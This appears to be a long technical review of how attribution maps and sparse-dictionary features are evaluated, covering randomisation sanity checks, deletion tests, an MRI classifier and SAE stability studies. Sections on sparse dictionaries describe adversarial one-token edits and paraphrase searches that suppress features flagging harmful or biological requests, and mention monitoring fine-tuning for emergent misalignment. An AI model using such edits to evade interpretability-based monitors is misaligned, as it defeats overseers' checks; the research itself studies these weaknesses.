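Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a map should depend on the weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. Part of their objection concerns SSIM. For matching patches A and B of two maps, it is

[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)],

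where μ is a patch's average, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance between the patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the maps are unrelated noise, σ_AB is zero and the score is close to its minimum, so a method that produced fresh noise every time would look extremely sensitive to the weights. Gradient maps are noisy, which helps them pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested how much noise matters by averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing. Similarity rose strongly for gradient methods but barely for guided backpropagation. The largest gap between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another network, so noise seems to explain a small part of the difference.

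Binder and colleagues also object that randomising from the output downwards leaves much of the network intact. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass stays irrelevant however the later layers are randomised. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. They consider a neuron with random weights that receives two equal-sized groups of activations, one at least ten times as strong as the other. They prove that when the strong group raises the neuron's value, the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of raising it by more. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. Randomising that layer may barely alter the output, in which case a faithful map should barely change either.

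When Hedström and colleagues started from the input end instead, every method's maps changed faster, including those from guided backpropagation. Accuracy fell to chance after the first randomised layer in either order. The order had little effect on how the methods ranked, though. What did change the ranking was a new score, which randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

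(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e).

e and ê are the maps before and after, and ξ is the entropy of their values, which measures how evenly the values are spread over their range. Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient with this score. But in some settings, random attributions also ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP, so the new score isn't a reliable way to rank methods either.

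Other similarity measures can also miss changes in a map. The maps (0.8, 1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1, 0.8) rank three patches in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two lists, is 0.95. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original after full randomisation, but the top tenth of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 11%, about what chance would give. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) found that one randomised detector produced checkerboard patterns, which kept SSIM high even though the pattern had shifted. Another of their detectors contained no ReLU, so guided backpropagation was identical to the plain gradient and passed the test.

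The test also needs a cut-off for how much a map must change for the method to pass. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) counts two maps as similar only if their SSIM is at least 0.99, so a method can pass even if its map changes very little. Hedström and colleagues found that the maps from every method they tested changed to some degree, so every method passed when the test was treated as a yes-or-no check.

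A pass shows that the map depends on the weights in some way, but not that the highlighted pixels affected the prediction. Sarpong and Commey note that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative. The plain gradient passes, yet a manipulator can change its map at will. A clear failure is more informative because it means the map cannot help debug that model, provided the network's behaviour changed and the images could have revealed the difference.

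### Removing the highlighted pixels

Deletion and insertion tests keep the model unchanged and check whether the highlighted pixels affect its output. *RISE* (2018) proposed both as ways to evaluate attribution maps. Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first and records the model's confidence at each step. If the map is right, confidence drops quickly and the area under the confidence curve is small. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area is better.

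Suppose we remove an image a quarter at a time, starting with the quarter the map ranks as most important, and the model's confidence goes 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3. The area under this curve is 0.425. Removing the quarters in random order might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, with an area of 0.6. The map's area is lower, so its ranking is better than chance.

A removed pixel has to be replaced with something, and confidence may fall just because the resulting image looks unrealistic. If any black square drops confidence to 0.3, the curves for a perfect map and a random map are both 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, so the two maps get the same score.

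Retraining the model on altered images would make them familiar to it, but the test would then evaluate a different model. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the image's class, since blacking out exactly the pixels of a bird leaves a bird-shaped hole. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that this leak strongly affects the results. Their alternative, ROAD, fills the removed areas so that their shape is harder to detect. It requires no retraining and reduces computation by up to 99%.

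Deletion and insertion can also rank maps differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharply focused maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. It treats deletion as the better measure because its early steps stay close to the real image.

Tests that alter parts of the input may also disagree with randomisation tests. Binder and colleagues replaced image regions with blurred copies and found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted the effect on the output substantially better than the plain gradient or integrated gradients did. Blurring also produces unusual images, but the result is a reason not to discard a method for every purpose because it failed one test.

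### A breast MRI classifier

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much the choice of replacement matters, using 1,022 single-breast scans labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained a vision transformer, which divides images into patches, on 792 scans and tested the maps on 116. They removed patches in steps of 5% and averaged the deletion scores over the three classes.

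They replaced patches with black, with white, or with the darkest value in the scan. The fourth option, attention masking, blocks the rest of the transformer from drawing on the removed patches, so nothing has to take their place. Lower scores are better:

| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
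| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and the other two combine the transformer's attention weights with gradients. With black patches, no method is clearly better than removing patches at random. All the scores are near one third, roughly what we would expect if the first black patches made the classifier give much the same output for every scan. With attention masking, every method in the table does much better than random removal.

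Poolpol and colleagues say that fixed replacement values separated the methods poorly from random because they made the images unrealistic. That can't be the whole explanation, since their white patches were just as far outside the normal range as the black ones and still separated the methods from random. They also stress that the ranking of the top two methods depends on the replacement, but those differences are small and the confidence intervals overlap. The stronger finding is that a hospital using black patches could have concluded that none of these maps was useful.

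They also tested whether the best maps scored well because they were made for a specific class. Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes worsened its deletion score under attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. The same averaging worsened gradient attention rollout's score from 0.336 to 0.409, about level with a map of the last layer's attention weights, which ignores class. Comparing a class-specific map with one that ignores class therefore measures both how well the method finds important regions and whether it uses the class.

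The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, so the ranking may not carry over to better models. Attention masking may also create conditions that were absent from the transformer's training. The scores also don't fully describe the maps. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout scored almost equally but highlighted noticeably different regions on scans without a lesion.

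## When sparse-dictionary features change, has the model changed?

A changed list of active features is weak evidence that the model has changed. A sparse dictionary keeps a few features for each activation and discards thousands of others, so a slight shift in the activation can swap one feature for another. Some swaps reflect a change in the model, but most published experiments make it hard to tell which.

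### How a small shift changes the list

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, write the two halves of an SAE as

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc),

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Multiplying the activation h by a matrix and adding constants gives every feature a score. The function φ then sets most of the scores to zero.

The three common choices of φ are ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero; top-k, which keeps only the k highest scores; and JumpReLU, which keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. With ReLU, a feature that is about to switch off already has a value near zero, so losing it changes little. The other two rules can cut a large score straight to zero. For example, if a JumpReLU threshold is 1, a score of 1.01 stays the same but 0.99 becomes 0.

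Suppose a dictionary has two features, whose scores are the two numbers in the activation, and a top-k rule with k = 1. The activation (1.00, 0.98) gives z = (1.00, 0). If a change of wording moves the activation to (0.98, 1.00), z becomes (0, 1.00). The cosine similarity between the two activations is 0.9998, but between the two feature lists it is zero, so someone reading the labels would see one concept replaced by another.

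Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens with real paraphrases. They trained top-k dictionaries on GPT-2 and recorded how far each active feature's score lay above the cut-off. Paraphrasing switched off 94.1% of the features closest to the cut-off and 0.6% of those farthest from it. Most of the losses were among rare features, which they define as active on between 0.5% and 5% of activations. Raising k made these less stable:

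| Features kept (k) | Rare features still active after a paraphrase |
|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% |
| 64 | 59.1% |
| 128 | 49.7% |

The total number of features in the dictionary made little difference. In the largest dictionary, reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 as k rose, so a developer who chose k by reconstruction error alone would pick the least stable version.

Huang and colleagues also trained a dictionary with an extra penalty that applies when a feature active on the original text doesn't score far enough above its nearest rivals on the paraphrase. On new texts, the share of rare features that stayed active rose from 46.7% to 55.5%. But the features also stayed active more often on mismatched paraphrases. The difference between matched and mismatched paraphrases rose only from 0.238 to 0.248, so much of the gain seems to come from features being harder to switch off in general.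 The penalty also didn't help on a larger model, Gemma 2 9B.

Stability under paraphrase isn't always desirable. A rare feature may detect a particular word or grammatical form, and it should switch off when a paraphrase removes that word or form.

### Replacing one word

Li and colleagues tested whether someone could deliberately change the sparse-dictionary readout. They paired unrelated texts, such as a harmful request and a harmless one, and searched for a one-token change to the first text, either a replacement or an addition at the end. They measured overlap, the share of the most active features two texts have in common. On Gemma 2 9B, a one-token change could nearly double the overlap with the unrelated text, or cut the overlap with the original to roughly 20–30%. When they targeted individual features, they could change the state of more than 60%, and of about 90% when the goal was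 to switch a feature off. They consistently failed only at switching on a text's lowest-scoring features, many of which probably never switch on for any input.

Ordinary synonyms had a smaller effect. Li and colleagues had another language model write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. Average feature overlap with the original fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and dictionary. The strongest and weakest features for each text, which they tracked individually, never changed state. So the features that changed were probably those of middling strength, as Huang and colleagues' results would predict.

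To test whether the model's own state had changed, Li and colleagues trained one probe for each model and dataset. The probes detected whether a text was harmful, positive in tone, about business, or about art and the humanities. After the adversarial changes, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often, and in several cases no more often. Li and colleagues concluded that the changes had left the model's representations largely intact.

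Unchanged probe results are weak evidence that the model's representation has not changed. Each probe measures one broad property, and an activation has thousands of dimensions that can change in other ways. If "Bank profits rise" becomes "Bank profits fall", a business probe should give the same answer, but a good dictionary should show different features. The search could choose any token, regardless of its meaning. Li and colleagues assume that meaning changes roughly in proportion to the number of tokens changed, but a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

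They also read the model's summaries of the altered texts and found that the new tokens rarely appeared in them, which is some evidence that the general topic survived. But attacks meant to disrupt the original features worked better in deeper layers, which they explained by saying that small changes to the input can have disproportionate effects on the model's activations. If so, some of the feature changes they measured accurately reflected a change in the model. Measuring how far the activations moved, and whether the model's outputs changed, would be a better test than the probes.

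### Worst cases and guarantees

Ladner and Althoff studied neighbourhoods of paraphrases instead of single examples. In their "workplace culture" example, a paraphrase seems to hide a dangerous request, but the example is less direct than it appears. The original sentence asks how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment, and one paraphrase changes "someone" to "somebody". On the original, four of the eight strongest features in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary had biological labels, such as mold growth and cellular processes. In the second readout all four were gone, and features for professional accountability and research methods were among those that replaced them.

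But the second readout came from a search, not from the "somebody" sentence. Ladner and Althoff recorded the model's activations for several paraphrases, marked out the region between them, and searched it for the point that most suppressed the biological features. There may be no sentence that produces this point. The example shows that a small move in activation space can hide the dangerous reading, but it doesn't show that swapping in a synonym did so.

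They used the same kind of search to compare five families of models. For each sentence, they drew a box around the activations of its paraphrases, letting every coordinate range from its lowest to its highest observed value. A box can include a lot of territory that no paraphrase reaches. If two paraphrases give the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also contains (1, 0). They then searched for the point whose 20 strongest features differed most from the original 20, and scored the overlap as

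J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists of 20 that share 13 features score about 0.5. Averaged over layers, the results were:

| Model | Tool | One synonym | All earlier content words | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
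| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

With full rephrasing, overlap for the SAE fell to 0.05 in the worst layer of GPT-2, or about 2 shared features out of 20. Neither type of tool was consistently more stable. The figures probably overstate the effect of a typical paraphrase, because each comes from the worst point the search could find in the box. They may understate the worst case, since the search can miss worse points.

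Because a constant readout would score a perfect 1, Ladner and Althoff also require the dictionary to approximate the model throughout the box. They call an SAE δ-equivalent to the model if every activation h in the box satisfies

‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ,

which means that no single coordinate of the reconstruction is off by more than δ. For a transcoder, the same limit applies to the difference between its output and that of the layer it imitates. A constant readout would fail this test unless the model's activations were constant too.

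The box contains infinitely many points, so nobody can check them one at a time. A search for bad points gives a lower bound, since the true worst error is at least as large as the worst one found. For an upper bound, Ladner and Althoff used a verifier, a program that calculates the range of values each part of a network can take over the whole box. If a feature's score is 0.6h₁ − 0.8h₂ and each coordinate can move by 0.1 in either direction, the score can move by at most 0.14. Carrying such ranges through the dictionary gives a certified bound, a limit that the error can't exceed anywhere in the box. On GPT-2, both the search and the verifier found larger errors in later layers, so the trend can't be due only to the verifier overestimating errors.

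The roles are reversed for overlap, where a search gives an upper bound on the minimum and the verifier proves a lower bound. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible score.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the SAE for one layer of GPT-2 with a penalty on the calculated range of its errors. This cut the certified error bound by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14. The median bound was still around 50, even though the typical box extended only about 0.7 from its centre in its widest coordinate. The retrained SAE was worse very close to the original activation, where its median bound for boxes extending 0.01 in each direction was 30, compared with 11 before retraining.

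Retraining did little for the features themselves, as only 2 or 3 of the original top 20 were certain to remain. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the model, because GPT-2's own predictions sometimes change when a synonym replaces one word. That is a fair reason not to attribute every change to the dictionary, but it doesn't by itself explain why 17 or 18 features have no guarantee. The calculation compares each feature's lowest possible score with other features' highest possible scores, even if no single activation produces both. It also allows every coordinate to change at once in the direction that lowers a feature's score. If a feature's weight vector has length 1 and is spread evenly over GPT-2's 768 coordinates, moving each coordinate by 0.1 can shift the score by 0.1 × √768, or about 2.8. Many features without a guarantee might therefore stay in the top 20 under every real paraphrase.

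### Fine-tuning the model under a fixed dictionary

One way to study what fine-tuning has changed inside a model is to freeze a dictionary trained on the original model and apply it to both versions. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, did this with Gemma 3 1B. After the model was trained on 2,000 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, its activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, but the similarity between the feature lists was only 0.557. Chopra concludes that the apparent stability of the activations masks substantial changes in meaning, and that these changes must come from the model because the dictionary was frozen.

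If the dictionary is frozen, any change in the features must have begun with a change in the activations, but the two changes can differ greatly in size. In the two-feature example, activations with a similarity of 0.9998 produced features with a similarity of zero. The similarity of raw activations can also understate a change. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.96 differ by 28% of that length. A large component common to all activations can hide an important change. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98 although the second number has changed sign.

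A more informative comparison includes the part of each activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, e = h − ĥ. If primes mark the fine-tuned model, then

h′ − h = W_dec(z′ − z) + (e′ − e).

In the two-feature example, with a decoder that simply copies the scores back, this gives

(−0.02, 0.02) = (−1, 1) + (0.98, −0.98).

The features appear to change 50 times as much as the activation, but the change in the error cancels almost all of this, so the drift is mostly a product of the dictionary. If the error changes little, the features account well for what happened in the model. If the error changes a lot without cancelling the change in the features, fine-tuning has moved the activations in ways the dictionary cannot express.

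A null comparison would also help, such as shifting the original activations by the same distance in random directions and seeing how much the features change. Chopra compared the main directions of change with one another, but not with random directions.

The way features are selected can also create an apparent finding about the model. Chopra's method takes the ten most frequently flipped features for each unusual direction of change. For safety training, it found three such directions in an early layer and one in a late layer, which gives totals of 30 and 10 features. Chopra reports that safety training was the only task to disrupt more features in the early layer than in the late one, but these totals are weak evidence of how many features changed.

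A fixed dictionary can also score well on a badly damaged model. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) applied a published dictionary to Gemma 3 1B after setting half of the model's weights to zero. The share of variance the dictionary failed to reconstruct rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%, and the average number of active features went from 11.4 to 11.0. But the model's perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so the pruned model could no longer usefully predict text.

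The reconstruction score alone doesn't justify Borobia and colleagues' conclusion that developers can keep using existing dictionaries after this kind of pruning. The damage may be in later layers, or in parts of the activation that contribute little to its variance. There is some sign of the second possibility. When they trained their own dictionaries on the intact model, with every coordinate rescaled to the same variance, 64 active features still left 37% of the variance unexplained. The published dictionary's excellent score may therefore depend on a few very large coordinates.

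Training a new dictionary on the altered model would improve the fit, but the retraining itself could also change the features. Borobia and colleagues found close matches for fewer than 4% of features between dictionaries trained on the same model from different random starting points. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that vary between runs still lie in recurring regions of activation space, so some dictionaries differ partly because they describe the same region with different axes.

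Researchers can also train a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, on both models together. Some concepts then appear to exist only in the fine-tuned model, but Minder, Dumas and colleagues warn that the way the crosscoder enforces sparsity can produce this appearance (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, 2025).

Feature drift can help predict a model's behaviour even if the features are labelled wrongly. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a baseline that runs a frozen 256-feature dictionary on 115 neutral prompts throughout fine-tuning. A separate statistical model uses the drift to predict emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow training on a narrow task. The prediction only requires the drift to track behaviour, which developers can check directly.

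### When the data change instead

A dictionary can also stop fitting a model whose weights haven't changed if the inputs differ from those used to train the dictionary. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a change in the directions in which activations mostly lie. If the old activations lie along one line and the new ones along another 30 degrees away, a dictionary that covers only the old line misses sin² 30°, or 25%, of the new activations' squared length.

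For the general case, let Π_new be the projection onto the r main directions of the new activations and Π_dec the projection onto the r main directions of the decoder. Lim and colleagues define the gap between them as

Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dec‖_F,

where the subscript F means the square root of the sum of squared entries. They prove that the avoidable loss L, which is the loss beyond that of the best possible set of r directions, satisfies

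(γ/2)Δ² ≤ L ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2)Δ².

Here λ₁ and λ_d are the average squared sizes of the new activations along their strongest and weakest directions, and γ is the difference between the values for the r-th and (r+1)-th strongest directions. When γ is above zero, any mismatch increases the error, and reducing the mismatch lowers the upper limit on that increase.

Their remedy does not change the encoder, so every input activates the same features with the same strengths. It rotates the decoder towards the new directions and then refits it to about 2,000 new activations. They tested it on a GPT-2 transcoder with prompts designed to induce false statements. Substituting the transcoder's output for the original caused an error of 0.0473 in the model's predictions before the remedy and 0.0014 after it. Removing the 32 most important features also had a larger effect on the predicted token, and the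 normalised score rose from 0.74 to 0.96. This second measure partly depends on the refit, because the decoder determines what removing a feature subtracts.

Rotation alone closed the gap completely but lowered the removal score from 0.74 to 0.44. Aligning the dictionary with the data therefore does not necessarily make it faithful.

Lim and colleagues compared the same three features before and after the refit, on one prompt whose next word was "American". They calculated how much the features together raised the scores of nationality words relative to unrelated words, and the total went from −0.55 to +1.39. Features that had seemed to oppose the right kind of answer now seemed to support it, although the model, the list of active features and their strengths were the same both times. As Lim and colleagues acknowledge, keeping the activations the same doesn't guarantee that a feature keeps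 its meaning or effect. A label based only on the inputs that activate a feature would not show this change.

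## Do good scores show that a sparse dictionary found the model's own features?

A sparse dictionary can do well on the usual tests even if the model it describes was never trained, or if half of the dictionary's weights stayed random. Good scores are therefore weak evidence that its features are the model's own. Experiments that change a feature and observe the model's behaviour give better evidence, though most cover only single features or narrow tasks.

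### What the scores measure

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers rely on indirect scores. The most common is explained variance,

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²,

where E is an average over many inputs. It is 1 if the dictionary rebuilds every activation perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average activation. Components that vary a lot dominate this score whether or not they affect the model's output. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe a dictionary that spent 593 features on the direction with the most variance, although that direction had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first position in the text.

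In automated label scoring, a language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a label for it, then uses the label to predict which other texts will activate the feature. A feature that responds to a single word can easily get a high score.

Sparse probing picks the feature whose activity differs most between texts with and without some property, such as a positive tone, and trains a probe on that feature alone. A dictionary has tens of thousands of features, so one may match the property by chance.

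Causal editing tests whether changing features changes the model's answers. In the RAVEL benchmark, the experimenter copies selected feature values from "Tokyo" into the model's processing of "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving the others unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

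These scores are also noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each test five times on one dictionary, changing only the random seed. A difference between two single runs was reliable only if it was at least about 0.016 on label scoring, or 0.035 on single-feature probing. When many features were removed at once, two other scores in the benchmark suite, which measure how cleanly a dictionary separates concepts, got worse as training went on.

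A score with little noise can still be invalid. Shi and colleagues report that in Chanin's tests on artificial data, probing accuracy stayed above 0.99 while the average similarity between learned and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea behind weight randomisation for attribution maps to sparse dictionaries. They used the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

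- the trained model
- the model as it was before training began
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread
- the same, but with the trained word vectors kept
- a noise control, which kept the trained weights but replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

They trained a new dictionary for each version and layer they tested, so the features could differ between versions, and the features did differ. The score did not reflect the difference. This is a different failure from that of an attribution map that looks the same after randomisation.

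For each dictionary, Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features. It was then given texts with some tokens marked and used each label to judge whether those tokens activated the feature. The noise control scored near chance, and random networks scored much closer to the trained model than to the control. Results for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. Explained variance showed broadly the same pattern.

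A random network can score well because it preserves structure in its input. Suppose an input is h = Dz, where z is mostly zeros and the columns of D are feature directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wh = (WD)z,

which is a sum of the same few features pointing in new directions. A dictionary can find those too. Real networks also apply non-linear functions, but small experiments by Heap and colleagues suggested that a random two-layer network can make its input look even sparser. The noise control removes this structure at the source, because a word no longer has a consistent vector.

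Heap and colleagues point out that preserving or amplifying sparse structure is a basic computation, and a dictionary may describe it faithfully. If so, a good score for a random network may be correct, but the same score for a trained network doesn't show that the dictionary found anything the network learned.

One measure did separate the two. Let p_t be the share of a feature's total activity that falls on token t, counted over the texts that activate it most strongly. The entropy,

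H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t,

is 0 for a feature active on only one token and 3 for one spread evenly over eight. In the trained models entropy rose in later layers, while in the random ones it tended to stay low. High entropy is not enough by itself, since the noise control had high entropy throughout. But the trained model had some features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels, which is what we would expect of an abstract concept.

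The labels could hide this difference. One feature from a randomised model was labelled "adjectives that describe size", but the active word was "small" in all three of its strongest examples.

Two earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues note that in one of them, Bricken and colleagues' 2023 work on a one-layer transformer, label scores distinguished trained networks from random ones well. Heap and colleagues' own results partly agree, because random networks scored relatively low at the smallest Pythia sizes and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

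The other study, by Karvonen and colleagues in 2024, used a transformer trained on chess games. Shi and colleagues give the results for its best dictionaries:

| Measure | Trained network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Single features that match facts about the board | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Rebuilding the board from features | 0.85 | 0.01 |

Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. Another likely reason is that the chess scores test for particular information, the position of the pieces, which a network has to work out from a list of moves. But pieces on their starting squares can inflate these scores. At an early layer where probes found little board information, rebuilding the board still scored 0.52, and this fell to 0.01 once the experimenters ignored those pieces.

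### Tests with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each dictionary exactly 3,200 features and the right level of sparsity. They counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some dictionary direction was above 0.8.

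They compared TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries with two other designs. BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of activations, and Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%.

Much of this gap arises because some features were active far more often than others. The most common were active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about 3 in a million, with frequencies spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 8% of features therefore account for about 55% of all feature activity, so a dictionary that finds only those can explain much of the variance. If the 43% of features that TopK found were also the most common, they would account for nearly 99% of the activity.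 Counting every feature equally therefore understates how well these dictionaries describe typical inputs, but a safety researcher may be looking for one of the rare features.

In a simpler version, every feature was equally common, so frequency can't explain the results. BatchTopK still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. The features in both versions were independent, unlike those in real text. On a separate artificial data set with related features, TopK again recovered them best.

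When features are related, the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once, can favour the wrong ones. Shi and colleagues review a case called absorption. Suppose one direction, a, means "starts with S" and another, b, means "is the word *short*". They are at right angles and have length 1, and the activation for "short" is a + b. A dictionary with separate features for a and b has a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 on this word. A dictionary that replaces b with a combined feature in the direction of a + b, and keeps the S feature off for "short", has a penalty of only √2, or about 1.4. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so training favours the one with the combined feature.

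Something like this happened in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, where a feature for words beginning with S did not activate on "short" and a feature for the word itself activated instead. Removing the "short" feature lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to wrong letters, by more than 6. No other feature had an effect as large as 0.5. The label "words beginning with S" would therefore be right for most words but wrong for "short".

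### Dictionaries with random parts

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and restricted what the dictionary could learn. They used three designs:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, but the encoder can still learn when each feature should be active.
- A frozen encoder keeps the random weights that produce each feature's score, while the thresholds and the decoder can learn.
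- A loosely frozen decoder can turn each direction, but only while its cosine similarity to the random starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.

The paper's headline comparison is 0.87 for frozen dictionaries against 0.90 for fully trained ones on label scoring, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. These figures don't all come from the same design. For BatchTopK dictionaries at the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training seeds, the results were:

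| Design | Explained variance | Single-feature probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Loosely frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No frozen design matched the fully trained dictionary on every measure. The frozen decoder came close on probing, but its editing score was only slightly above 0.5, the score we would expect from an edit that did nothing. The loosely frozen decoder matched full training on editing but scored lower on probing.

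Label scoring and probing depend on when features are active, which the encoder determines, so freezing the decoder still lets training change the part these tests measure. Freezing the encoder is a more direct check, and it did lead to lower label scores. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7, while the fully trained dictionary averaged 0.90.

Across two models, several layers and two dictionary designs, fully trained dictionaries did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each design had only three seeds, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the dictionaries were equally good. The editing test was also uninformative at a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, where even fully trained dictionaries scored little more than 0.5.

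### How much can a loosely frozen dictionary learn?

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the loosely frozen decoder has almost no chance of finding a true feature. The model's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the probability that a given direction lies within the allowed distance of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That is correct, but a dictionary direction can be useful without matching a feature that closely.

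Suppose a dictionary direction starts at s, and the true feature t is at right angles to it. The decoder can turn the direction to

v = 0.8s + 0.6t,

which still has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with s but now has a similarity of 0.6 with t. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Four dictionary features can also turn towards t from different starting points, and because their random parts partly cancel, their average would have a similarity of about 0.83 with it.

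The experiments suggest that the decoder's freedom to turn away from its random start matters. With the same kind of random start, the editing score was 0.562 for a completely frozen decoder. It rose to 0.681 when the decoder had to stay within 0.95 of its start, to 0.712 at 0.90 and to 0.728 at 0.80. Even small turns recovered most of the benefit of full training, so the editing result does not show that random directions work as well as learned ones.

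An editing score does not measure how closely a dictionary's directions match the model's features. A direction with a similarity of 0.6 to a feature would count as a miss in the paper's own artificial test, yet a dictionary limited to such matches can edit as well as a fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation rather than a verdict against sparse autoencoders, and that narrower conclusion still holds. They also found that after 10% of ordinary training, most directions were still close to their starting points, although explained variance had already reached 0.82, near its final value of 0.86.

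### Different seeds, different features

Two sparse dictionaries trained on the same model can learn mostly different features, which shouldn't happen if training simply uncovered the model's own. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of about 33,000 features on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They paired the features one to one and called a pair shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% for larger dictionaries trained on Llama 3 8B.

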